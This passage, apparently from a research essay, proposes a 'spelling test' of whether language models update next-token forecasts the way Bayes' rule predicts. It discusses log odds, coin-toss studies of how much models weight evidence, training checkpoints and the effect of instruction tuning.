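Log odds are the natural scale for these comparisons. In the spelling test, each British word should add $\log 3$ to the log odds, whatever the starting probability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far scientific evidence moves a model's log odds from their value before any evidence.

Yang and colleagues also blocked attention from the answer position to chosen words, while leaving those words in the prompt. Blocking the ending of the closest example had the larger effect in models that preferred copying, while blocking the word that specified the request (such as "many") had the larger effect in models that preferred the correct answer. This method locates the information a model uses, but the size of the effect is hard to compare with Bayes' rule because the intervention puts the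 network in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing words in the text is a cleaner way to test how the amount of evidence affects the answer.

The researcher could also find a type of document that British and American writers produce equally often. The correct forecast there is 0.50 before any further evidence, the same as in the original type of document after two British words. With only two possible readings, the next update depends only on the current odds and the new word, so one more British word should raise both forecasts to 0.75. A model could match the Bayesian forecast in both prompts before that word and still fail this test.

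Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, give a reason to expect trouble. They showed models a record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, then added the same new tosses to both. Write $\pi$ for the share of heads in the original evidence and $\kappa$ for the share in $m$ new tosses. They fitted the model's final forecast with

$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa,$$

and took $w = ma/S$ as the number of new tosses that the original evidence was worth to the model. For a Bayesian with 64 original tosses, $w$ is 64, whether the evidence is a record or a summary.

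Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when given as a record and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the figures were between 58 and 67. The task is still coin tossing, and the figures for the largest models come from answers to a question about the coin, not from next-token probabilities. But the results show that the form of the evidence can matter as much as its amount, so the spelling test should vary the form too, for example by replacing a passage with a statement of which words it contains.

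Li and colleagues also found that showing models with 8 to 12 billion parameters a record of coin tosses changed their forecast of the next toss, but hardly changed their stated estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which output to measure. The spelling test should measure the next-token probability, because that is what pretraining optimised.

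**Other sizes and stages of training.** If larger base models come closer to the reference than smaller ones, limited capacity or training is a likely cause of the smaller models' shortfall. Li and colleagues used their smaller models to make seven predictions about the larger ones, and fixed those predictions before running the larger models. Doing the same here would stop a researcher from adjusting the prior separately for each model.

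Testing saved checkpoints can show when the behaviour appears during training. Yang and colleagues found that between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested word began to affect OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. A model might likewise begin to respond to British words long before it gives them the right weight.

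Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version could show whether tuning changes only the prior. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that it does. In the spelling test, suppose tuning raises the prior odds against a British writer from 9:1 to 81:1. If nothing else changes, each word should still multiply the odds in favour of a British writer by 3, so the tuned model should need exactly two more words than the base model to reach any given probability. It should give a probability of 0.10 after two words and 0.90 after six. If each word instead multiplies the odds by 1.5, tuning has changed how the model uses the evidence.

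Some failures would be stronger evidence against the Bayesian account than others. A starting probability of 0.13 instead of 0.10 could come from an error in the estimated prior, and a failure that appears only after instruction tuning is weak evidence about pretraining. It would be much harder to reconcile the account with a base model that gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.34, 0.43 and 0.50, if the corpus confirms that the words are independent and that "colour" follows four of them 90% of the time. The same is true of a model whose forecast barely changes when the British words are replaced, or one whose response to the same word depends on how it reached its current odds.

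Testing one pair of spellings would not settle the question either way. A model could have learned this distinction unusually well because it is so common in text. The researcher would need to repeat the test with many pairs of readings, including some that are rare in the corpus. These could be the legal and everyday meanings of a term, or two conventions for writing dates. If a rival rule with no more adjustable parameters than the Bayesian one consistently predicted the base models' forecasts better on new prompts, the Bayesian account would be wrong for those tasks, even if the models' answers were usually correct.
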